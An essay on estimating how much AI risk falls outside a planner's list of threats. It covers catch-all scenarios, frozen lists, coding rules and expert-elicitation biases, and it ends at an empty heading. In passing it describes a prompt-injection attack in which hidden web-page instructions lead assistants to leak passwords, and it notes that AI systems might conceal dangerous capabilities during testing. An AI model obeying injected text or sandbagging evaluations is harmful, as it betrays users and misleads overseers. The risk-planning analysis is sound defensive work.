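# Assigning probability to unimagined routes of attack in AI defense planning

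## What the estimate is and why AI planners need it

People who plan defenses against dangerous AI usually work from a written list of *routes*, or ways in which an AI system, or someone using one, could cause serious harm. For example, a chatbot could coach an untrained person through growing a pathogen. The planners judge how likely each route is and how much damage it would do, and they spend accordingly. Engineers assess nuclear plants in much the same way, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They list accident sequences, estimate the probability of each and add them up. In both fields, some of the eventual harm will come by a route that nobody wrote down, so a sum over the list leaves it out.

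Planners can try to estimate the probability of attack routes they have not imagined, and setting a budget more or less forces them to. A hypothetical agency has 100 million dollars to spend on defense against harm from AI, and it lists four threats: help with biological weapons, automated cyberattack, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over an AI system. If it spends everything on those four, it assumes that other threats are negligible or that money cannot reduce them. If it holds some money back, it needs a reason to hold back 10 million rather than 40 million. Both choices depend on a judgment about unlisted threats, and stating that judgment as an explicit estimate, even a rough one, lets critics correct it.

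### The terms, with an example of each

An *unlisted route* is one that was missing from the planner's written list when the planner finalized it. Suppose many banks use payment agents that run on the same AI model, all the agents misread an unusual market signal in the same way, and payments stop across a country. Nobody attacked the banks or manipulated the public, and the operators could have switched the agents off at any moment. None of the agency's four entries covers this case. Someone else may well have described this failure in print, but it is still unlisted for an agency that did not write it down.

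The definition is deliberately relative to the planner. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox, where other people had put a rattlesnake. Anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Anyone can check what a dated document contains, but it is hard to establish afterwards what a planner failed to imagine.

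The *catch-all* is the "other" entry in a list, for everything the list does not name. The agency's catch-all would be a fifth entry, and it would include the payments failure. The *residual share*, *u*, is the fraction of total expected harm that comes from unlisted routes. Total expected harm is the sum of each route's probability times its damage. If the agency expects $10 billion of damage from AI over its planning period and attributes $2 billion of that to routes outside its four entries, *u* is 20 percent.

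A count of events measures something else. The *unlisted rate* is the fraction of events, by number, that came from unlisted routes. Suppose the agency looks back on ten serious incidents that together did 1,000 million dollars of damage, and finds that two of them came by unlisted routes and did 500 million of it. The unlisted rate is 20 percent, while the unlisted share of the harm is 50 percent. Writing *v* for the unlisted rate and *r* for how many times worse the average unlisted event is than the average listed one, the two quantities are related by

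*u* = *vr* / (*vr* + 1 − *v*).

In the example, the unlisted events averaged 250 million dollars and the listed ones 62.5 million, so *r* is 4 and the formula gives 0.8 / 1.6, or one half. It is often easier to get *v* than *r* from records of past events. A planner who uses *v* as the value of *u* assumes that unlisted events do the same damage, on average, as listed ones.

The agency can spend its money in three ways. *Targeted hardening* makes a listed route less likely to succeed, for example by paying DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. *General resilience* reduces harm whichever route is used. A hospital that can run for two weeks without networked computers is better off whether the outage began with a cyberattack or with the payments failure. *Search* tries to find unlisted routes, for example by hiring testers to look for harmful uses of a new model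 outside the four entries.

Search moves a route of attack from the catch-all to the list, so defenders can harden against it, but search alone doesn't block the route. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) base a proposal for AI risk analysis on this shift. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already happened. Scenario writers move events from the first group to the second, and insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate their probabilities and losses. Their precedent is the US terrorism insurance program, whose administrators asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a more routine form of search called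 hazard identification. Teams typically run this structured brainstorming exercise early in a project to identify hazards, the events that might trigger them and the controls already in place.

The residual share matters to the budget because it limits how much harm defenses on the listed entries can prevent. Perfect defenses on all four entries would still leave a fifth of the expected harm if *u* is 20 percent, and half if it is 50 percent. The share also changes as defenses improve. If the agency halves the 8 billion dollars of listed harm and leaves the other 2 billion alone, *u* rises from 20 to 33 percent, even before any attacker responds by switching routes. An estimate of *u* therefore needs a date, because it applies only to a particular list and state of the defenses.

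### Three things that planners call unknown

In a 2002 briefing quoted in IEET's *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, famously distinguished "known unknowns", the things we know we do not know, from "unknown unknowns", the things we are not aware of. The agency needs a somewhat finer division, because an event can surprise it for three reasons, and only two of them involve gaps in the list.

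The event may belong to a new kind of route, like the payments failure, or it may be a new variant of a listed route. Suppose the agency listed "automated cyberattack" with break-ins at power companies in mind, but an attacker hides instructions in public web pages, and office AI assistants follow them and hand over their users' passwords. The attack fits the listed route, but the agency had not prepared for it. The event may also belong to a listed route whose probability was set too low. For example, the agency gave mass manipulation a 1 percent chance per year, and it happened in the second year, though the agency may just have been unlucky. A misjudged probability calls for better forecasting. If the agency counted misjudged routes as unlisted, it would inflate *u* and draw money away from routes it already knows how to harden.

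New kinds and new variants both affect completeness, and whether a variant counts as missing depends on *grain*, meaning how broadly or narrowly the planner draws the entries. Kaplan and Garrick noted that their scenarios were really categories. "Pipe break" covers many kinds and sizes of break, each with slightly different damage. If the entries are broad enough, almost any list is complete. A commenter on Dickens's essay *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* similarly suggested that few unknown dangers to humanity as a whole may fall outside the usual broad headings, but many may fall within them, including new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. Dickens had tried to write a complete taxonomy and gave up after about a dozen categories, one of which was extinction through a global loss of the motivation to reproduce. Such categories were easy to produce, but they explained too little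 about causes for anyone to assess their probabilities, and Dickens thought a proper taxonomy would probably be too large to be practical.

A broad entry on a list of threats can include a variant that nobody has identified. Dickens recounts that nuclear weapons existed from 1945, and people talked a great deal about whether they could end the world, but nobody identified the mechanism of nuclear winter until the early 1980s. "Nuclear war" was on everyone's list, and people were right to fear it, but shelters against blast and fallout do little for a population whose harvests have failed. The useful test for a planner with a budget is therefore whether the hardening bought for an entry would also have worked against the variant. If not, there is a good case for counting the variant as unlisted.

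### Where the catch-all came from

Kaplan and Garrick defined a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* has a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets, {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for scenarios 1 to *N*. They were writing partly in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents. The critics had argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite, that any written list is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about were the ones the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point and added one more scenario, number *N* + 1, which they called "other". The objection then becomes a question about what probability to assign to that entry, and analysts can look for evidence on it as they would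 for any other. In this notation,

*u* = *p*₍N+1₎*x*₍N+1₎ / Σ *pᵢxᵢ*, with the sum running from 1 to *N* + 1.

Kaplan and Garrick would have had reservations about that fraction, because they objected to defining risk as probability times consequence. The product treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as equals. The agency has to compare unlike things to set a budget, so it can hardly avoid such a reduction. But it can show the probability and the damage alongside *u*, since a residual share made up of many small surprises calls for different preparations from one made up of a single unlikely disaster.

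They also answered the critics' conclusion that reactors should not go ahead. They argued that the alternatives to reactors carry risks too, and that any analysis of those risks will also be incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot favor one option over another. That is correct, but some analyses may miss more than others. An analysis of a technology with decades of operation behind it probably misses less than an analysis of one that appeared last year, so a planner comparing the two needs to estimate how much each one misses.

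Their handling of the evidence is less helpful here. They observed that the "other" category never contains any past events, because analysts give each such scenario its own entry once it occurs. They proposed to treat this record as evidence and apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new information. The record does bear on the scenarios that are still missing, but analysts cannot use it to measure how often surprises have occurred, because they reclassify each one. To measure that, they need a *frozen list*, a list saved from before the events, so they can count the events that fell outside it.

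In a 2018 keynote address, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick still singled out incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Unlike the early critics, he argued that analysts know how to make fuller assessments but leave things out because regulators do not require them. He wanted nuclear assessments to include, among other things, accidents at several reactors at once, failures of power and communications around the site, and sabotage. People had already thought of all of these, but the agency's definition of "unlisted" still covers them when an assessment leaves them out.

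Philosophers have used the same device when listing threats to human survival. The list from John Leslie's book *The End of the World*, as reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), includes "Something-we-know-not-what" twice, under natural disasters and under man-made ones. Leslie compared such threats to the hole in the Antarctic ozone layer, a nasty surprise produced by technological advance. The phrase "catch-all category" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which includes an entry called "Something unforeseen" in each of its four classes of catastrophe. Bostrom ordered the entries by rough probability, and among sudden disasters the unforeseen one ranks seventh of eleven, ahead of natural disease and asteroid impact. He didn't give it a numerical probability, but others, including Toby Ord, have since done so.

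### Why the problem is sharper for AI

Regulators of most technologies know what harm looks like before they estimate how often it will occur. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage is and how serious it is, but not how often the drug will cause it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with frontier AI, nobody can fully list the events that need probabilities. This is partly because AI changes quickly. Dickens distinguishes dangers that are possible today but unnoticed from dangers that will only become possible with future technology, and expects harder thinking to help with the first kind but probably not the second. In AI, the future technology may be a few months away, so the agency's list can go out of date within a budget year.

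The record of past cases is also short. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn. A planner with few past cases is also prone to what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

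Unlike an accident, a deliberate attack can exploit whatever the defenders neglected. A sufficiently capable AI system might even find routes that its defenders could not think of at all, a problem called cognitive uncontainability. Stelling and colleagues add that advanced systems might conceal dangerous capabilities during testing, which would make the evidence behind the list unreliable. Even a careful test of a listed route covers only that route. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which researchers playing hostile groups planned biological attacks, and access to a language model of that time made little difference. Newer models might well change that result, but the exercise would still not answer the question Carpenter and colleagues raise, which is whether the same teams, if free to choose, would have found another way to use the model for mass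 harm.

AI companies have so far done little about the gap in their published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Nine monitored between two and four domains of risk, such as cyberattack or biological and chemical weapons. No company scored above 10 percent on committing to a process for identifying new domains. Amazon and G42 indicated that adversarial testing might turn up novel risks, and NVIDIA that it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a deliberate effort to find them. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it publishes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also notes that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, which can obscure the risks that arise from how people configure it, who has access to it and what they connect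 it to. The payments failure is a risk of that sort, and no test of a single agent for dangerous capabilities would have found it.

The agency first writes its list and freezes it, since "unlisted" has no meaning without a dated list. It then gathers evidence on how much such lists miss, from expert judgment, historical records and the rate at which people are finding new routes, and combines that evidence into a number or a range. Much of the historical record covers accidents and epidemics, in which nobody chooses the route, so the agency next corrects its figure for an adversary that does choose. After that it can divide the 100 million dollars. A large residual share, *u*, does not by itself determine how to divide the money. Dickens notes that known dangers look easier to reduce and that the world already neglects them, so an agency could accept a high *u* and still put most of its money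 into hardening, if a million dollars spent there prevented more harm than a million spent on resilience or search.

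## Writing the list so that omissions can be counted

To count omissions, a planner has to do five things before the events happen: choose the harm to avoid, decide how specific the entries will be, write them, date and freeze the list, and write a rule for deciding whether a later event was on the list. This work is mostly clerical and takes little effort, but it is hard to do honestly afterwards, when everyone knows what the list should have contained.

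### The harm and the grain

The choice of harm determines which events count. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only events that kill all or almost all humans, and they explicitly exclude extinction through falling birth rates. The hypothetical agency sets a lower bar, counting any event in which an AI system, or someone using one, causes a death or at least $10 million in damage. Smaller events are out of scope, however surprising, and need their own label so that nobody counts them as unlisted. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used such a label when they sorted 6,639 incidents into a security group's 20 candidate risks for software built on language models. A biased hiring tool, for example, does real harm but is not a security flaw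 in a language model.

Deciding how specific each entry should be is harder. Suppose an attacker sets an AI agent to work on a company that supplies scheduling software to hospitals. The agent gets into the company's test environment, a copy of its systems where engineers try out new code. It finds working passwords for the customers' networks there and uses them to shut down twelve hospitals. Whether the agency's list includes this event depends on how narrowly the agency defined its entries.

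| Grain | What the frozen list contains | Code for the hospital event |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | "Cyberattack" | Listed |
| Middle | "Attack through a software supplier" | Listed |
| Narrow | "Attack through a supplier's tampered update", but no entry for "attack through a supplier's test environment" | Unlisted |

Every row describes the same event. An agency can improve its record by writing broad entries, and a hostile critic can demand narrower ones until every event counts as unlisted, since no two attacks are alike in every detail. The rate of unlisted events therefore means little unless the planner also states how specific the entries are.

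As with nuclear winter, the best grain for a planner with a budget is the one at which the defenses differ. The agency had prepared for supplier attacks by paying hospitals to check the digital signature on every software update, which reveals tampering, but this attack didn't involve tampering with an update. A rule that suppliers must keep customers' live passwords out of test systems would have stopped it cheaply, but nobody proposed the rule because nobody had written the route down. At the middle grain, the agency would record that it had foreseen the attack, even though the defense it paid for did nothing to stop it. The agency should split an entry when two cases under it need different defenses, and only then. Test environments at hospital suppliers and at bank suppliers can share an entry because the same defense works for both.

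Security catalogs already include entries at close to this level of detail. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance*, part of a public catalog of software weaknesses, sets out four levels, from most to least abstract: "pillar", "class", "base" and "variant". MITRE defines a base weakness as one that is still abstract but has "sufficient details to infer specific methods for detection and prevention".

Narrow entries are harder to apply, though. Lambros and Wilson had three language models vote on each incident and checked samples by hand. For the best entries, 93 percent of the incidents the models assigned belonged there. For a narrow entry on attacks against the databases that language models search by similarity of meaning, only 13 percent did, largely because the models confused it with the neighboring entry on poisoned data. Many such mistakes would not affect a count of omissions, since an event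 filed under the wrong entry is still listed, but misjudging whether an event fits any entry at all would.

The agency can also record each event at several levels of detail. US injury statistics do this with numeric codes, as *AISA* (2026), a proposed system for construction safety, explains. The first digit gives a broad division, such as transportation incidents, and each further digit narrows it. An analyst who disagrees with the agency's chosen level can then recalculate the unlisted rate at another. The agency should still choose a main level before it asks experts for estimates, because the way a list is divided affects the probabilities people assign.

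### Concrete routes and logical divisions

A planner can list concrete routes, such as a chatbot helping an amateur grow a pathogen, or divide all possible cases using a question whose answers cover every one. Critch and Tsimerman ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. This gives five categories, and any event in their scope must fall into at least one. *TASRA* (2023) similarly sorts societal harms from AI into six types with an "exhaustive decision tree".

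A division can be complete in this sense and still leave the planner unprepared. *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes a scheme by Roman Yampolskiy that sorts dangers by when an AI system became dangerous and what caused it. A person who uses a language model to write fake political news belongs under deliberate misuse after deployment, as do the amateur with the pathogen and the attacker who shuts down hospitals. Three of the agency's four original threats would share one category, even though their defenses have nothing in common.

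*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) applies logical division to the ways humanity might survive AI. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, and the taxonomy gives two ways for each to be false. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity ("alignment"), or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones ("oversight"). The probability of destruction is the probability that all four routes to survival fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of success given that the earlier ones failed, that probability is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent.

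The split between the two premises is exhaustive, but the four stories beneath it may not be. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, describes a future in which many superhuman systems coexist, some or all of them hostile to human goals and outside human control. None can destroy humanity because the others might stop it. AI has not stalled, the systems are not aligned, and people are not overseeing them. *AI Survival Stories* mentions this case as an extreme form of oversight, but Dung argues that the paper's arguments about oversight don't seem to apply to it. If rivalry between systems would save humanity one time in five when the four stories fail, the estimated risk falls from 6.25 percent to 5 percent. Omitting a survival story makes the estimate too high, while omitting a route from a list of threats makes it too low, so Dung recommends using the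 first method for an upper bound and the second for a lower bound.

Dung also rejects the obvious repair, which is to add a last story defined as everything the others leave out. He argues that the estimate depends on which scenarios someone explicitly considered when making it, and that nobody can judge the probability of an entry without some concrete idea of what is in it. This is a serious objection to the catch-all as Kaplan and Garrick conceived it, and it works against an expert who tries to estimate the catch-all by picturing its contents. It has less force against an estimate from a track record, because an insurer can know that 5 percent of past claims had unexpected causes without being able to picture next year's. A frozen list supplies that kind of record, although the past rate may not hold in future.

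In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the rivalry case as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. It would be odd, they argue, if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. People can trust the party list because they have seen many guests fail to turn up, but nobody has watched a civilization live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI, so Cappelen and colleagues' confidence in their own list has to rest on theory.

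The taxonomy also omits much of what a defense planner needs, because Cappelen and colleagues deliberately set aside how AI would destroy humanity, whether with weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an agency that listed "oversight fails" as an entry would combine all of those routes into one. Cappelen and colleagues do show that their four stories call for different strategies. Oversight, for instance, calls for better tools to detect and disable misaligned systems, while alignment may call for treating AI systems as partners. The agency should also divide its list by the response each case needs, but much more finely.

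The agency should use both methods, with a logical division to reveal neglected areas and concrete routes to fill them. In engineering, *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) compares a workshop's list of hazards for a medical robot with a systematic method, in which an analyst takes each step of the robot's use and applies prompts such as "other than" to find ways it might go wrong. The method found every hazard on the workshop's list and some new ones, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The workshop also included a safety analyst, so shared knowledge may partly explain why the method found everything on its list, but the new hazards are still a gain.

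Even after a systematic search, a planner does not know how much is missing. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) describes a search that combined driving scenes, malfunctions and operating modes for a driverless roadworks truck. For manual driving alone, the search generated 5,328 events, of which the engineers judged 238 hazardous. They could not prove that the set was complete, and they knew of no way to measure its completeness. If planners freeze their list, they can at least check later events against it and count the ones it missed.

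### Freezing the list and coding events

To freeze the list, the agency saves a dated version and never edits it. It adds new routes to a new dated version, and checks each event against the version in force when the event became known. This is necessary because published catalogs keep changing. MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalog of how attackers behave, now has three levels, which Portland State University's *Adversary Models* lists as tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. But MITRE (2020) describes the sub-techniques as an addition in the March 2020 version, so an analyst who counts omissions from "ATT&CK" without naming a version has not specified the level of detail to use.

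Next to each entry, the agency writes the defense it would buy. An event is then coded as listed if some entry's planned defense was meant to stop that kind of attack or failure, and as unlisted otherwise. The event is still listed if that defense failed, because the agency needs better defenses but did not overlook the route.

The rule should also define what counts as one event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats this as unsettled, including whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times. The agency counts a campaign as one event, however many victims it has, and counts a later campaign by someone else using the same route as a second event. If that route was missing from the frozen list, both events are unlisted.

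The agency now has a longer record of 40 incidents of 14 kinds. It froze its list after the first 20. Of the 20 that followed, 3 used unlisted routes: the payments failure, the hospital attack, and the attack on office AI assistants through hidden instructions in web pages. The unlisted rate, *v*, is 3/20, or 15 percent. Dividing by all 40 would understate the rate at 7.5 percent, because the first 20 could not have been omissions when the agency already knew about them as it wrote the list.

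With so few events, one doubtful coding decision moves the rate by 5 percentage points. Two people should therefore code the events separately, preferably people who did not write the list and have no stake in its success. The second coder in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) received only the category definitions and 20 incident descriptions, and agreed with the author on all 20. Some cases were still ambiguous. When a chatbot invented legal citations, both coders classified the incident by its consequence, legal liability, rather than its mechanism, a false output. The agency's coders should classify by mechanism, because defenses act on the route of attack.

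Suppose each of the agency's coders marks three of the later incidents as unlisted, but they agree on only two of them, the payments failure and the hospital attack. The first coder's third case is the web-page attack. The second coder's is a scam that used cloned voices to rob pensioners, because the list mentioned such scams only against companies. They agree on 18 of the 20 incidents, or 90 percent, which sounds excellent. But most events are listed, so two people who guessed at the same rates would often agree too. Cohen's kappa, which *SoK* (2026) describes as a measure of agreement adjusted for chance, allows for this. Chance agreement here is 0.15² + 0.85², or 0.745, so

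κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

By comparison, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classifies outages by cause, also reports about 90 percent agreement, but its kappa is 0.89. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, treats findings as provisional when a related measure is below 0.80. It also measures agreement before the coders discuss their differences. The agency should do the same, because agreement after discussion is weak evidence of how clear the rule is.

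The coders then settle the two disputed cases by the rule. The defense planned against voice scams, a delay on large transfers to new accounts, was meant for this kind of fraud whoever the victim was, so the pensioner case is listed. Nothing planned under the cyberattack entries was meant to stop an assistant from obeying a web page, so that case is unlisted. The total is three again, but the agency should also report that the coders' original judgments allowed a range of two to four, or 10 to 20 percent.

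### Signs of a bad list

Some entries are too broad to be wrong. One test is to ask the writer for a serious AI event that the entry would not cover, which is hard to find for "misuse of AI by criminals". Definitions can also make a claim too broad to be wrong. Vredenburgh, another critic of the survival stories, points out that AI systems spread through finance, government and the military could gradually weaken them all until a shock causes a catastrophe, even if technical limits had stopped AI from becoming much more capable. Cappelen and colleagues answer that systems able to cause extinction slowly would already be powerful enough that such a future would not count as a technical plateau. This definition is consistent, but it means that no catastrophe caused by AI could count against the plateau story.

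Other entries get broader after the event. In the same reply, Cappelen and colleagues say that their stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive, especially if oversight includes weaker AI systems controlling stronger ones. They present the taxonomy as a proposal for others to refine, and widening a category in response to a critic is fine in philosophy, but it hides omissions from a count. If the agency decided after the hospital attack that "tampered update" had meant any attack through a supplier, its unlisted rate would fall from 15 to 10 percent. If it went back to its four original headings, "automated cyberattack" would also cover the web-page attack, and the rate would be 5 percent, even though its defenses would have stopped none of the three attacks.

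## Asking experts how much risk belongs under "other"

The agency has frozen its list, and the quickest way to estimate how much the list misses is to ask experts, who can answer in an afternoon, while a useful record of incidents takes years. But psychologists have studied such questions since the 1970s and found that the answer depends heavily on how the list is presented. People tend to forget what a list leaves out, which makes their estimate for "other" too small. They also lean towards giving every entry an equal share, which can make the estimate too small or too large.

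### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people forget causes that are not listed. A fault tree is an engineer's diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, and the one in the study showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

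Two other groups of students saw shorter trees, each with three of the named branches removed. Cars can still fail in the ways a shorter tree leaves out, so these students should have assigned the missing branches' share to "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that students with the full tree attributed 39 percent of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 percent to "other". Students who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 percent under "other", but they put 14 percent. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent.

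| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" as it should have been | "Other" as answered | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

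The mechanics were professionals with about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since on the same shortened tree the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16 percent. The comparison is rough because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little. Every week, mechanics see cars that will not start and find out what was wrong. Experts on AI catastrophes get no such feedback, so they may do worse than the mechanics did.

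In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore lower an expert's estimate of the total risk as well as the share under "other". An agency that used the same panel for both figures would underestimate both.

The "correct" figure of 46.8 percent comes from the answers of other students, and nobody compared it with repair records, so the full-tree group may have been wrong too. The experiment shows only that the groups' estimates were inconsistent. That is still a serious problem for a planner, because two panels with the same beliefs could give the agency very different values of *u* if they saw lists of different lengths.

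### Why people forget what is missing

The shortfall has at least three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes. Psychologists call this *availability*, the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. People may also be unsure where a cause belongs, which is a problem of *ambiguity*. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable might count it as a battery problem because the starting-system branch has been removed. Or people may give the tree too much *credibility*, assuming that a competent designer would have included everything important.

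Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed how people generated causes of the fault and sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem wherever the tree's designers could not eliminate it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should look like.

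This suggests it will not help much to warn experts that a list is incomplete. The instructions in the car study already told people that the branches "probably don't cover all possibilities". Experts need to think of some of the missing routes before they answer. That fits Dung's objection to the catch-all.

Experience can also limit what comes to mind. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates, who studied flood plains and found that managers treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. Kates blamed an inability to picture floods that had never occurred. AI experts who have just read about several cyberattacks may similarly fill the catch-all with more cyberattacks, most of which the list already covers.

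### How the wording changes the number

Tversky and Koehler offered a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

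*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

A description that lists the possibilities it includes tends to get more support than a single phrase that covers the same possibilities. Tversky and Koehler call this listing "unpacking".

Suppose an expert's support for each of the agency's four original threats is 2, and the support for "anything else" is 1. The catch-all then gets a probability of 1/9, or 11 percent. If it is rewritten as "failures of payment systems, attacks on office assistants, or anything else", and each of the three parts gets a support of 1, its probability rises to 3/11, or 27 percent, although it covers the same threats as before. Unpacking the listed threats has the opposite effect. If the agency splits its four entries into eight narrower ones with a support of 1.5 each, the original "anything else" falls to 1/13, or about 8 percent.

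Splitting entries wherever the defenses differ creates a problem for the agency, because narrower entries tend to raise the true share of risk under "other" while lowering the experts' estimate of it. Fischhoff and colleagues saw a similar effect in their car study, where people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two.

*Support Theory* also reports that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies rather than probabilities. The agency should therefore ask experts "how many of the next 100 incidents" rather than "what probability". This won't eliminate the effect, because the students in the car study showed it even though they were dividing up 100 delays.

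The theory does not support a fixed correction either. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities will add up to 100 percent. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some totals above 100 percent and others below it. An expert who gives listed routes 70 percent might therefore give unlisted routes 20 percent when asked about them on another day.

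The drift towards equal shares is a separate bias. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* calls it *partition dependence*, because people's answers depend on how the possibilities are divided up. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* describes experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) in which small changes of wording shifted people's estimates just by suggesting a different division.

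*Interior Additivity* models a judgment as a mixture of the person's own support for an event and a starting assumption that all the events are equally likely. If an expert's own belief is *b*, the question offers *n* options, and the expert puts a weight *w* on the equal split, the answer is

*j* = (1 − *w*)*b* + *w*/*n*.

Suppose an expert believes that 10 percent of incidents will come from unlisted routes but gives half the weight to an equal split among the options. If the only options are "listed" and "unlisted", the expert will answer 30 percent. With four entries and "other", the answer is 15 percent, and with eight entries and "other", it is just under 11 percent. The equal split can also lower an answer. An expert who believes the figure is 40 percent would answer 30 percent when given four entries and "other".

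Partition dependence probably explains part of the car results. Each shortened tree had four branches, so an equal split would have put 25 percent under "other", well below the 44 to 61 percent that consistency required. But all three groups put less than 25 percent there. A pull toward an equal split could not have lowered their estimates below 25 percent, so the forgetting must also have had an effect.

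### What AI researchers answered in 2020

In August 2020, three researchers put a question with an "other" option to people who worked on AI safety and governance. They wrote to 135 researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents supposed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible:

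- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world
- many AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about
- developments in AI make a war between humans much worse
- someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answers for the five named scenarios ranged from 10 to 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. The means were 15 to 18 percent for the named scenarios and 25 percent for "other". Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (completely certain).

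The means for the named scenarios are close to 16.7 percent, the share each would get in an equal split over six options, largely because strong disagreements between respondents averaged out. Nearly all respondents (96 percent) gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more.

"Other" was above an equal share on both measures, so any tendency to divide probability equally would have lowered it. If respondents put half their weight on an equal split, a mean answer of 25 percent would reflect an average belief of about 33 percent. The equal share also depends on how the survey divided the named scenarios. Three of the five involved misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, and combining them would have raised an equal share from 16.7 percent to 25 percent.

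The survey is good evidence that specialists disagreed and that many thought the best-known scenarios left out a good deal. It can't supply the agency's residual share. Respondents were judging existential catastrophes, while the agency also counts far smaller events. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, so at least one person had already imagined each of these, though most had no public write-up. The organizers also told respondents not to give estimates for scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour. That rule is sensible for named scenarios, but respondents couldn't meet it for scenarios that had never occurred to them.

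The question had other flaws. The organizers acknowledged that the scenarios were not cleanly separate, and a reader pointed out that their definition would cover a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI system could have prevented. The answers are also six years old and predate the general use of chatbots and AI agents. Even without these problems, an agency would need to ask its own experts about its own list.

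### Toby Ord's number for unforeseen risks

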